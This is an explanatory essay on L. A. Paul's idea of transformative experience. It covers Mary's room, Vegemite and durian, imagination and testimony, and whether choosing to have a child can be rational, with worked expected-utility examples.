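# Transformative experience and the limits of learning what future outcomes feel like

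## What makes an experience transformative

In philosophy, a transformative experience is one that teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. M. J. Crockett's examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include parenthood, emigration, bereavement, war, love and serious illness. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) and used it to raise a problem about rational choice. People usually make large decisions by imagining what life would be like under each option and picking the better one. Paul argues that they cannot do this rationally when an option involves a transformative experience, because they do not yet know what that life is like and may want different things once they are living it.

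### Two kinds of transformation

An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what something is like, meaning how it feels to experience it, and they could not have learned this without an experience of that kind. ("Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge.") An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of who they are.

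Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, shows that the epistemic kind can occur alone. The philosopher David Lewis, who had never tasted it, wrote that no lesson about the taste, however thorough, would tell him what it was like. Trying it for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like but rarely changes their values. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, allows an exception for Australians who have been away from home for a long time.

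Personal transformation can also occur without any new kind of experience. A lawyer who has defended tenants for years might, over another decade of similar work in the same office, come to care mostly about her firm's standing. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that everyday experiences can together change a person as deeply as any single dramatic event. They also point out that many of the deepest changes come from accidents, illness or violence, which nobody chooses, whereas Paul's problem concerns experiences that people do choose.

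Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), her summary of the book, Paul holds that finding out what the experience is like changes what the person values. Rebecca Chan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, allows that the personal change may simply happen alongside the new knowledge, though someone facing the choice has the same difficulty either way.

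The definition is about kinds of experience. A second slice of toast with Vegemite will differ a little from the first, but the eater already knows that kind of experience. The same event can therefore be epistemically transformative for one person and routine for another. On Paul's account, description fails to convey a new kind of experience because it relies on experiences the listener has already had. Telling someone that Vegemite resembles Marmite, a British spread, helps only if they have tasted Marmite. After the experience, a person can imagine other situations that involve it, which they could not do accurately before.

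Both halves of the idea predate 2014. Lewis had written about what only experience can teach, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had argued in 2006 that certain big decisions fall outside ordinary standards of rationality because they change the person who makes them. In the survey *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) finds earlier traces in moral philosophers going back to Henry Sidgwick, and credits Paul with combining the two halves to pose a distinct puzzle about decisions. Paul's paper on choosing to become a parent circulated before her book. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) ran a piece on it in March of that year, while it was still awaiting publication in the journal *Res Philosophica*.

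### What a rational choice needs

Paul's problem challenges a standard account of rational choice, in which a person should pick the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how good it is by the person's own preferences. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

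Chan's example is a bet on the Kansas City Chiefs to win the Super Bowl. Suppose that the team has a 50% chance and that a winning $100 bet brings a profit of $105. Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. Then:

- Betting: 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5
- Not betting: 0

So the person should bet. To reach that answer, they needed the probabilities, a utility for each outcome, and stable preferences to determine those utilities. If they had been about to stop caring about money, 105 and −100 would have been the wrong utilities.

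Epistemic transformation may prevent a person from assigning utilities to outcomes. If the $105 were replaced with a sealed box whose contents have utility *u*, betting would have an expected utility of 0.5*u* − 50, which is better than not betting only if *u* is above 100. A gambler who has no idea what is in the box cannot tell whether *u* is that high, even knowing the exact odds. Paul compares a person facing an epistemically transformative experience to someone who does not know what the prize in a lottery is. She accepts that a rough estimate would be good enough for ordinary purposes, but claims that the person has no grounds for even a rough one, so an estimate that turned out to be correct would still be a guess.

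Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. One of them, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. These rules do not remove the difficulty, because nobody can identify the least bad outcome without some idea of how bad each one is.

Personal transformation threatens the stability of the preferences, and it can do so even when the person knows everything about the outcomes. Chan retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit a fortune, and he expects that wealth may cost him his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he must decide today whether to sign the fortune away, and that his utilities, with numbers invented for the purpose, are these:

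| | By his present preferences | By his later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fortune away | 10 | 1 |
| Keep it | 2 | 8 |

He isn't missing any information. He should give the money away according to his present preferences, but keep it according to his later ones. The rule of maximizing expected utility doesn't determine which set of preferences he should use.

The young man could combine the two columns using a method proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a person weighs the preferences of their past, present and future selves and maximizes the total, much as a society might combine the preferences of its members. If he gives his present preferences a weight *w* and his later ones the rest, giving the money away scores 1 + 9*w* and keeping it scores 8 − 6*w*. Giving it away scores higher only if *w* is above about 0.47, and neither column contains a reason to choose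 one weight over another. The method also assumes that a 10 for the young man and an 8 for the older one are on the same scale, and Chan notes that philosophers still dispute whether such comparisons are possible. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future self as if it were somebody else.

When an experience is transformative in both ways, the chooser faces a harder choice than the young Russian, who could at least fill in the table. Someone considering a radically new kind of life cannot enter a figure for that life in either column, and does not know what preferences the right-hand column would record. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul calling the problem "doubly serious" for this reason.

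One way to resolve the conflict with decision theory is to deny that rational choice requires people to consult their utilities. Paul assumes that utilities are real features of a person's mind, such as the strength of their preferences, and that a rational person bases decisions on them. Many economists instead treat utility as a summary of what people choose. On that view, as Villiger explains, a decision is rational if the preferences behind it are consistent, and a person can rationally choose a life without knowing what it will be like. But this does little to help the people Paul is writing about, who are still trying to work out what to prefer.

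### Subjective value

The utilities that Paul thinks are out of reach are subjective values, her term for the value to a person of living through an outcome, including what it is like. The beliefs, emotions and desires that make up a lived experience contribute to this value, as well as sensations.

Subjective value differs from both moral value and happiness. A man who thinks a war is unjust can rationally refuse to join it without knowing what soldiering is like. A woman mourning a friend may place a high value on living through her grief, and would turn down a pill that replaced it with contentment. Bykvist reports that Paul sets morality and "mere happiness" aside in the book, while conceding that people can choose rationally on such grounds.

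Paul therefore argues only that people cannot rationally make transformative decisions on the basis of what they think the outcome will be like. Some summaries make her conclusion broader, such as Crockett's in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which presents it as the claim that people cannot make these decisions rationally. If a tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they would have a good reason to try it, whatever it tasted like. Paul thinks that such reasons are rarely enough when the stakes are high, because the unknown subjective value might be so great, or so terrible, that it would outweigh everything the person does know. Other philosophers reply that commitments and objective goods often settle such decisions. They are surely right about some of them, including the one about the unjust war. But many people choose a career or a country by what they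 expect the life to be like, and it would be strange to tell them that this should not count.

Bykvist has a more damaging objection. If an experience's subjective value depends on the person's own response, so that it has value for them to the extent that they care about how it feels, then they do not need to know what it is like. They only need to know how much they will like it, and they might find evidence of that in how other people have fared. They do not need to be certain, since expected utility takes uncertainty into account. Bykvist grants that there would be a real problem if a person could not form reasonable probabilities about their own future responses, but he thinks Paul has not shown this. He concludes that transformative choices are difficult mainly because people's deepest values change, and much less because they do not know how the new life feels. If he is right, evidence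 about other people may help a great deal in deciding whether to try a new food. It helps less with a choice like the young Russian's, where he could know exactly how he would respond and still not know whether to judge by his present values or his future ones.

### Idealizing a preference

Idealizing a preference means replacing what a person wants with what they would want if they were better placed to judge. Suppose a diner with a nut allergy orders a curry, unaware that it contains cashews. If she knew, she would want something else, and a waiter who knows about both the allergy and the cashews should go by that preference. We can idealize much further by asking what a person would want if they had all the relevant information, made no mistakes in their reasoning and had as much time to reflect as they liked.

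The idea has many uses. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges" such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out, argue that these help people choose what they would judge best for themselves. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever they would want if fully informed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more.

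Idealized preferences look like a promising answer to Paul because they seem to address two problems with transformative choices. If a person cannot assign a utility to an outcome, they appear to lack information, which idealizing adds. If their present and later preferences conflict, they could defer to the preferences they would have if they clearly understood both lives.

Paul briefly considers a similar case, in which a perfect physical duplicate of you has the experience and then tells you what value to assign to it. She accepts that you could then use decision theory, even though she doubts that the duplicate could convey what the experience was like. She dismisses the case as science fiction with no bearing on real decisions. That is fair for someone deciding now, but in principle she has conceded a good deal. An idealized preference is very like advice from such a duplicate, and on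 her own account you could use that advice without knowing what the experience is like.

However, if the experience was personally transformative, living through it has changed what the duplicate cares about, so the advice reflects what the life is worth to someone with those new preferences. A duplicate who had stayed at home would still share your preferences, but would know no more about the new life than you do. Pettigrew has raised a related worry that when a nudge changes the people it steers, their later approval is a poor test of whether it steered them well.

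More information might still help if a person could learn some of it without being changed by it, or if they already had reason to accept some of the changes. Whether it helps may depend on the experience, which could be anything from tasting an unfamiliar fruit to living in a way no human has tried. In each case, the question is whether any amount of information or reflection would let a person rank a life that they have not lived and that would change them.

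## Seeing colour or tasting durian for the first time

New colours and tastes are the easiest cases because they teach a person something, usually without changing what that person values. The best-known case comes from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red.

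Jackson used the case to attack physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. He argued that if Mary already knew every physical fact and still had something to learn, physicalism must be false. Questions about choice depend only on his premise that Mary could not have known what seeing red is like while she was still in the room. Amy Kind (2018) notes in *What Imagination Teaches* that even most opponents of Jackson's argument accept this premise, with Daniel Dennett and P. M. Churchland among the few who don't. In Paul's version, "ordinary Mary" knows no more about vision than most people do, and she also can't know what seeing red is like before she leaves the room.

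Mary can say which fruits are red when ripe, which shades people think clash, and how drivers respond to a red light, but she can't picture any of it in colour.

Anyone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, is in a similar position. Paul quotes people who have tried it. One says it smells like dead rats, and another says you either love it or despise it. The 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science agrees with Paul that newcomers cannot learn from such testimony what durian tastes like or how they will value it. The claim about taste is fairly convincing, much more so than the claim about value.

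### A new fact or a new ability

Defenders of Jackson's argument think that Mary learns a new fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, they hold that she could not have deduced the truths about what it is like to see red from everything she knew in the room.

David Lewis disagreed. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognize it, a view philosophers call the ability hypothesis. His earlier *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) has a slightly different list of abilities, which includes predicting one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

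Lewis explained the idea with an imaginary machine that has two parts. One is a data bank, which stores the information it is given and can reason about it. The other makes a template of any pattern it scans and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. If someone gives the data bank a complete description of a pattern the machine has never scanned, the machine can answer questions about the pattern but may still be unable to recognise it, because it has no way to turn descriptions into templates. Scanning the pattern would give the machine a template but no new information. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this.

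The two views differ over why lessons fail to teach Mary what red is like. If she lacks an ability, the failure is unsurprising, since nobody expects to be able to swim after a lecture on swimming. If she lacks a fact, the failure is harder to understand, because people can usually tell each other facts. Yuri Cath (2018) points out in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* that someone who knows when a play starts can normally pass that knowledge on just by saying so. If what red is like is also a fact, we need to explain why somebody outside the room can't write it down for Mary.

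Cath describes a case in which Mary has a "cerebroscope", which shows her the brain state of a person who is looking at something red. She points at the display and thinks, correctly, that *that* is how it feels to see red. Her answer is true, but most people would deny that she knows what seeing red is like. Cath adapts an explanation from the philosopher Michael Tye: Mary has the right fact but grasps it in the wrong way, because her idea of the feeling does not come from attending to an experience of her own. So someone who thinks experience teaches new facts can still agree with Lewis that lessons are not enough. Lessons might give Mary a true sentence, but not the concept she needs to understand it as other people do.

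Philosophers still disagree about which view is right. Stoljar, in *Lewis on materialism and experience*, considers the objection that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, in which case Mary would learn new facts in gaining her new abilities. Many critics read Lewis as saying that Mary learns no facts at all, but Schwarz argues that this is a misreading, because Lewis probably used "information" to mean only whatever rules out ways the world might have been. Jackson eventually changed his mind about his own argument against physicalism. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that it fails because enough knowledge of the physical world would in principle allow someone to deduce the redness of red things.

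A deduction that is possible only in principle is little help to someone deciding whether to try durian. People making that choice usually want to imagine eating it to see whether the idea appeals to them, and they need the ability to imagine it whichever theory is right. But Lewis's view makes partial success in imagining it easier to understand, since people can have an ability to a greater or lesser degree and may acquire it in more than one way. Lewis allowed that neurosurgery or magic could in principle produce the ability without the experience.

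Andrew Lee argues in *Knowing what it's like* (2023) that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. He imagines a Ms Scarlet, who also lives in a black-and-white room but spends five minutes a day looking at 100 labelled chips, each a different shade of red. She then has to identify the shades without their labels. She would do very badly on the first day and much better after a few months, so it seems natural to say that she first knew roughly what scarlet looks like and later knew exactly. Lee concludes that even Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, knew something about what it was like. However, Ms Scarlet improves by seeing more red, so her case shows that this knowledge comes in degrees, but not that a person can acquire any of it before having the experience.

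### Hume's missing shade of blue

David Hume described a case in which someone can apparently imagine a colour without having seen it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that people get all of their simple ideas from earlier sensations, then offered an exception to this rule in a passage that Nelson (1989) quotes in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue*. A man with thirty years of good eyesight has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other blues for him in order, from the deepest to the lightest. Hume thought the man would notice a gap and could fill it from his own imagination. He also thought the case too unusual to justify giving up the rule.

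If Hume is right, "only experience will do" is false as it stands. But the man in his example has seen the blues on either side of the gap and knows how each shade differs from the next, so he only has to continue a pattern. Mary has seen black, white and many greys, and continuing that series will never bring her to red. Durian is probably somewhere in between. It has plenty in common with other foods, but they don't form a graded series in which durian is the only missing step.

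*A Test* (2015) reports an experiment based on Hume's case, in which seventy-two students tried to work out the mixture of black and white in shades missing from a series. The gaps ranged from two to ten steps on a scale of 236. Four students succeeded on the hardest version, and all four said they had more experience with art than most people. This is weak evidence that anyone can imagine a new colour, because the students had presumably seen a lot of grey before and could have got the proportions right by judging the size of the steps, without picturing the missing shade. But the result does fit the idea, central to Kind's argument, that filling in such gaps takes skill.

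### Building up an experience in imagination

Kind calls the general method "imaginative scaffolding". A person starts with experiences they have had, then adds to them, takes things away and changes what is left. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can form a good idea of a hike to an oasis. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in his paper on what it is like to be a bat that no such series of adjustments would let a human know what a bat's experience is like. Kind doesn't try to show that it would, but she thinks the method works in many more cases than Paul allows.

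Kind argues in part that it is hard to say which experiences are of a new kind. Paul counts a first durian as new and yet another strawberry as familiar, but it is unclear how to count a canary melon for someone who knows honeydew and cantaloupe. Climbers describe Everest as life-changing, but an experienced mountaineer may already have climbed Kilimanjaro, used ice axes and oxygen masks, and been exhausted and in danger many times. Unless "climbing Everest" is its own kind of experience, it is difficult to find a kind that the mountaineer hasn't had. Kind accepts that borderline cases don't prove that there are no clear ones, but they do suggest that an experience can be momentous without containing much that is unfamiliar.

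Kind also argues that imagining is a skill, and that most people give up on it far too early. Her son needed hundreds of attempts, perhaps thousands, to learn a trick serve at table tennis, and he can still do it only about one time in three. But people who cannot imagine an unfamiliar feeling within a minute tend to conclude that it is unimaginable. Kind thinks we should judge what is possible by looking at experts. The inventor Nikola Tesla said that he could design a device, run it and correct it in his head before drawing anything. The animal scientist Temple Grandin tests her livestock equipment by imagining how cattle of different sizes and breeds would move through it in different weather. A similarly skilled imaginer might break the taste of durian into parts and work on each separately.

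Tesla and Grandin were doing something different from imagining a new taste. Tesla was working out how familiar kinds of parts would fit together. Grandin's designs succeeded because the cattle moved as she had predicted, which didn't require her to know how anything felt to them. Both could also build their designs and find out whether they had been right. Someone who tries to imagine durian as custard with onions in it can check the result only by eating durian, and by then they no longer need to imagine it.

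Kind would reply that imagination can be worth relying on without being infallible. That seems right, but people then need some reason to trust their own imagination. A cook might have such a reason if she often reads recipes for dishes she has never eaten, imagines how they will taste and turns out to be right. Her record is evidence that her imagination works on unfamiliar combinations. It is better evidence for a new soup than for durian, and evidence of this kind would give Mary no reason to trust her imagination about colour.

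Kind and Paul may disagree less than they appear to about the definition. Randell observes in *Familiar transformative experiences* that if people can imagine transformative experiences in advance, it is unclear how those experiences could be epistemically transformative. Kind mostly accepts this and concludes that far fewer experiences meet Paul's definition than Paul supposed, and that those few seldom matter to everyday decisions.

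### What other people can teach

Many people use testimony to try to convey what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam War veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might enlist and for politicians who might send them. Cath tries to explain how such a book could succeed, given that reading it is nothing like being in combat.

He distinguishes three grades of knowledge about how an experience feels. Gold knowledge comes from having had the experience. Bronze knowledge consists of true descriptions, without any relevant experience to fill them in. Silver knowledge lies between them and draws on experiences that are different but relevantly similar. Suppose an ambulance officer who has never been to war reads Marlantes. She has dealt with terrible injuries and with people who were in shock or violent, and she remembers how she felt. From the book she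 can learn which of those memories resemble combat, which she would not know otherwise, and where the resemblance ends. A reader without such memories would have only the descriptions.

Knowledge within each grade also comes in degrees. A reader who knows about soldiers' guilt and shame has some bronze knowledge, and one who also knows about their comradeship and elation has more. Gold knowledge is not always the most useful kind. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath, 2024) gives the example of a person who has been in a room many times but cannot form mental images because of severe aphantasia. Someone who has only seen a photograph of the room may be better at imagining what it is like to look around it.

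This account fits ordinary life well. It explains why both a nurse and a teenager can learn something from a soldier's memoir, and why the nurse can learn more. It also suggests how testimony and imagination might together help someone imagine the taste of durian. An experienced eater says which familiar flavours to combine, and the listener combines them in imagination.

But a partial resemblance can mislead. Cath discusses an Australian charity event in 2017 at which chief executives wore virtual-reality headsets that simulated homelessness. They knew that it wasn't real, that it would soon end and that they could leave at any time. The simulation might have accurately shown what a homeless person sees while leaving out the dread of having nowhere to go the next day.

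Durian presents a smaller version of the problem. Knowing what some parts of an experience are like does not tell a person how much they will enjoy the whole. If durian smells like a dead rat, as some people say, then a person who has smelled a dead rat has some silver knowledge of durian's smell. They would probably expect to hate the fruit, yet many people who notice the same smell love it. Blue cheese would sound just as bad to someone who had never eaten cheese and knew only that it smelled of feet.

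### A wholly new sense

All of these methods depend on some likeness between the new experience and an old one, and an entirely new sense might offer none. It seems unlikely to Kind that anyone could imagine an electric or magnetic sense, and a deaf person might be similarly unable to imagine hearing sound for the first time through a cochlear implant. But she also asks whether this conclusion is unfair to imagination. Cath puts the limit at what he calls atomic experiences, which are too simple to have parts in common with other experiences. He thinks seeing red may be one, although it is not certain that any exist.

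Kind takes her reason for doubt from Churchland, who uses music as an example. A trained musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from the names of its notes, while an untrained listener may hear the same chord as a single sound with no parts. Colours may also have a structure that people have never learned to notice. If so, Kind suggests, Mary could in principle build on the experiences she has had to imagine colours she hasn't seen.

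The comparison leaves out the fact that the musician can build the chord because he has already heard its notes. If red turned out to have parts, Mary could build it only if she had already experienced those parts in black-and-white vision. She might have experienced one of them, brightness, which would let her imagine how light or dark a tomato looks, but it is hard to see where she would have come across the rest.

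Even so, people may be able to know something about a new sense before they have it. McGinn, in *On Not Knowing What It's Like*, points out that people who wonder about a bat's echolocation have ears, have heard echoes and know what it is to judge distance by sight. McGinn puts the bat's experience as a whole at 95% knowable. The figure is not a measurement, but the reasoning is sensible. Someone about to acquire a magnetic sense could expect it to have a direction and to be stronger in some places than in others. Like Mary with her knowledge of brightness, they could predict how the new sensations would vary without knowing what any of them was like. It would be harder to predict the experience of a posthuman with many such senses.

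### Knowing how good it will be

Not knowing what something is like is different from not knowing how much you will like it. Suppose that a traveller who has never eaten durian is standing at a stall that sells it. She has heard that 40% of first-time eaters enjoy it. She would value an enjoyable durian at 10 and a horrible one at −20, because the taste would linger all evening, and walking away is worth 0. With numbers invented for the purpose, her expected utility from eating it is:

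0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−20) = −8

So she should walk away. But now her travelling companion tells her that he tried durian yesterday and loved it. The two of them have eaten hundreds of unfamiliar foods together, and his verdict has matched hers nine times out of ten, both for foods she liked and for foods she didn't. In 100 situations like this one, she would enjoy the durian in 40, and he would have enjoyed it in 36 of those. She would dislike it in the other 60, and he would have enjoyed it in 6 of those. Given that he did enjoy it, the chance that she will is 36 out of 42, or about 86%. Her expected utility is now:

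(6/7) × 10 + (1/7) × (−20) ≈ 5.7

She should eat the durian. Her companion hasn't described the taste, and she knows no more about what it is like than she did before he spoke.

She might reasonably worry that their tastes agree less about something as strange as durian, but eating it remains the better choice if his verdict matches hers more than 75% of the time. She might also worry that she based her values of 10 and −20 on ordinary foods, when durian could be worse than anything she has eaten. If his verdict matches hers nine times out of ten, a bad durian would have to be worse than −60, three times as bad as she assumed, before refusing it became the better choice. She could also limit a bad experience by spitting the durian out.

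This is a problem for Paul's argument, which needs a link between knowing what an experience is like and knowing its value. In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Cath sets out the argument in a general form. Applied to durian, it has two premises:

- You can know what eating durian is like only if you have eaten it.
- You can estimate the subjective value of eating durian, even approximately, only if you know what eating it is like.

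Cath objects that "know" must mean the same thing in both premises. If it means gold knowledge, the first premise is trivially true, but there is little reason to believe the second, because silver knowledge might be enough for an estimate. If it includes partial knowledge, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false. The traveller gives a further reason to doubt the second premise, since she can make a good estimate with hardly any knowledge of the taste.

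Paul could reply that the traveller has estimated only how much she will like durian. On Paul's account, a person assesses an experience's subjective value by imagining what it is like to have it. The traveller can't do that, but it is unclear why she would need to. By Bykvist's reasoning, good evidence about how she will respond is enough to choose by. Lewis's ice-cream example shows that imagining a taste is one way to predict whether you will want more of it. Asking a companion with similar tastes is another, and people sometimes make mistakes when they predict their own feelings.

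The traveller may also have a reason to eat the durian that doesn't depend on liking it. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, would try durian even if there were a good chance of disliking it, because knowing what it is like is worth something in itself. The traveller can value satisfying her curiosity without knowing what she will find out.

This kind of evidence is harder to get for bigger decisions. Nobody has watched a companion try hundreds of careers or countries first, and statistics about how parents fare describe people who may differ from the person deciding. Eating durian will also leave the traveller's other tastes unchanged, an advantage that better statistics would not provide. If one mouthful made people lose interest in every other food, her companion would still recommend it warmly, but his record of agreeing with her would no longer be a reason to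 listen to him.

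## Choosing to become a parent

Having a first child is Paul's main example of an experience that is transformative in both ways. Paul describes a couple who have the health and money to raise a child and are deciding whether to have one. They imagine life with and without a child and choose the one that appeals to them more. Guides for prospective parents recommend much the same approach, encouraging readers to picture themselves in five and ten years and to ask whether a baby would make their lives happier or more meaningful. Paul argues that choosing this way is not rational, whichever option people pick.

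### The argument and its limits

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument as a series of premises. For a first child, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a first child is epistemically transformative.
2. People therefore can't know what it is like before they do it.
3. If someone doesn't know what an outcome is like, they can't rationally judge its subjective value.
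4. If someone can't rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome, they can't rationally choose between options when one of them leads to it.
5. So people without children can't rationally decide whether to have a child.

Paul limits her conclusion to people who choose based on what they expect parenthood to be like. A farmer who wants children to help work the land, or a couple who need an heir, can decide rationally without knowing how parenthood feels. She thinks such reasons mattered more in the past, when people had little control over whether they had children, and that few people now choose this way.

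The argument applies just as much to people who decide against having children. Someone who values lazy weekends and dislikes other people's toddlers still doesn't know what it would have been like to have a child of their own.

Some people want children, cannot have them, and are deeply sad about it. Paul holds that their sadness is not rational if it comes from believing that parenthood would have given them the experiences they most wanted. She adds that it isn't blameworthy, and she expects some readers to find her conclusion offensive. The conclusion follows from her premises, but it covers fewer people than it seems to. Many people who cannot have the children they want are grieving for a child they would have loved, and that grief doesn't depend on a forecast of how their own lives would have felt.

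### How new the experience is

Paul compares a childless person to Mary in her black-and-white room, and argues that looking after a niece or nephew is not enough like having your own child, partly for biological reasons. Looking after a relative's child doesn't cause the large hormonal changes that mothers go through with pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding, or the hormonal changes that new fathers go through.

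Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, thinks that most people know more about what parenthood is like than Mary knows about what seeing red is like. She imagines a different Mary, who has also never seen red but whose room is pink. If this Mary enjoys pink and knows that red resembles it, she has some idea of what seeing red will be like. Most adults have likewise held a baby, looked after someone who needed them, and been angry with somebody they loved. Krishnamurthy treats parenthood as a collection of these familiar types of experience, so she denies that only parents can know what it is like.

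She is persuasive about much of what parents do. Parenthood lasts for decades, and a lot of it is packing lunches, arguing about bedtime and waiting outside swimming lessons. An aunt or a teacher knows a good deal about all of these. But a parent's attachment to the child may change how they feel. The aunt may be bored outside the swimming lesson while the father watches every stroke. If so, someone familiar with these activities could still be wrong about what being a parent is like, just as someone who has smelled a dead rat could be wrong about durian.

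Krishnamurthy also argues that Paul's standard would rule out predictions about almost anything, since nobody has eaten chocolate ice cream on this day, in this weather and in this mood. This argument is less convincing because Paul's claim is about kinds of experience, and she accepts that a person who already has a child knows something about having another.

### Treating the unknown value as a risk

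Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, argues that people can use expected utility to choose whether to have a child, even if Paul is right that they can't know what having one is like until they do. In the usual set-up, a person is uncertain about the state of the world, such as whether a coin will land heads. Pettigrew divides each state further by the utilities the person might turn out to have. The person can then choose without knowing how much they will value parenthood, as long as they know how likely each possible value is.

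Take a woman called Nadia, for whom remaining childless is worth 5. Parenthood will be worth either 10 or 0 to her, and *p* is the probability that it will be worth 10. Then:

- Having a child: *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*
- Remaining childless: 5

Nadia should have a child if *p* is above one half. Pettigrew imagines surveying a large random sample of the chooser's own population and finding that 70% of people assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. If Nadia has no other evidence, she could put her own chance of assigning it a high utility at 70%. Parenthood would then have an expected utility of 7, and she should choose it.

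The calculation also depends on the values 10 and 0. Paul considers a similar proposal to divide the possible outcomes of trying Vegemite into "delicious" and "disgusting". She replies that a person cannot put a value on either without knowing how intense the delight or disgust would be. If a bad experience of parenthood were worth −20 to Nadia instead of 0, having a child would be the better choice only if the probability of a good experience were above 83%, so 70% would not be enough.

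Pettigrew can answer that −20 is another possible value, which should get its own probability. He is right about the mathematics, but Nadia would find it hard to get these probabilities from the evidence. If a survey recorded that a stranger rated parenthood 3 out of 10, she would still have to work out how his 3 compares with the quiet life that is worth 5 to her.

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, tries to avoid this burden. If the experience of parenthood always outweighs everything else, as Paul thinks it might, a person only needs to know whether it will be good or bad. They can predict that from facts about the experience and about themselves. He calls the generalizations that support such predictions "linking principles". For example, depressed parents are more likely to have children with emotional or behavioural disorders, and parents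 of those children report more stress and lower well-being. A depressed person therefore has a reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect that having a child now would go badly.

Sharadin accepts that childless people cannot know what parenthood is like, but denies that this prevents them from judging its value. However, knowing whether parenthood is likely to be good or bad is enough only for someone who is nearly certain which it will be. Suppose Nadia has a 60% chance of parenthood being worth 6 to her and a 40% chance of it being worth 0, which gives it an expected utility of 3.6. If childlessness is worth more than 3.6 but less than 6, she should remain childless, even though parenthood would probably turn out better. She therefore needs some idea of how good and how bad parenthood could be.

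Dougherty and colleagues challenge the same premise with an imaginary funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and the thousands of people who have tried it all greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside but should obviously go in.

Watching other people also provides evidence of this sort. A lifelong teetotaller can see that a laughing drunk is having a good time, and anyone can see that a severely depressed friend is not. Nadia can watch her sister with a new baby on an ordinary day, when nobody is asking her sister to assess her life. Nadia may also have evidence about herself. Dougherty and colleagues describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves seeing children develop and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He clearly has some basis for estimating how much he would value being a father.

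They also point out that the premise would affect ordinary decisions. A woman deciding whether to go on a first date knows it has a small chance of eventually leading to children. Standard decision theory requires her to assign a utility to that outcome. If she can't, she cannot rationally decide whether to go. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices, which excludes examples like trying Vegemite, but the date could still lead to a high-stakes outcome.

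Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that she agrees with them about the closet. She thinks the difficulty arises when people differ widely in how they value an experience, as they do with parenthood. Her agreement is a large concession, because it means that someone can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. The remaining dispute is about how good the evidence from parents is.

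### What parents report

Paul divides people into four groups. Lucky parents are better off than they would have been without children, and unlucky parents are worse off. Childless people are lucky if they would have been worse off as parents, and unlucky if they would have been better off. If lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones, and unlucky childless people greatly outnumbered lucky ones, it might seem rational to have a child based on those numbers.

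The studies Paul cites, which date from 2013 and earlier, don't support that picture. On many measures, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average than people without children. People who had never had children were about as satisfied as those whose children had grown up and left home. Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon grouped parents by characteristics such as income, marital status, gender and education, and found no group with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Other results were more favourable. S. Katherine Nelson and colleagues found that fathers were more satisfied than men without children, but that mothers were not more satisfied than women without children.

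Paul concludes that people who accept the balance of this evidence should remain childless, whatever their own feelings about it. That doesn't follow. Whether a parent is lucky depends on a comparison between two lives that the same person could have had, while these surveys compare parents with other people. Imagine a town in which half of the adults are keen to have children and half aren't, with these levels of life satisfaction:

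| | Without children | With children |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 6 | 7 |
| Not keen | 8 | 5 |

Suppose everyone in the town gets what they want. Every parent is then one point more satisfied than they would have been without children, and everyone else is three points more satisfied than they would have been with them. But a survey would find an average of 7 among parents and 8 among everyone else, and a careless reader would conclude that having children lowers parents' satisfaction by a point. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because people have selected themselves into the groups that the survey compares.

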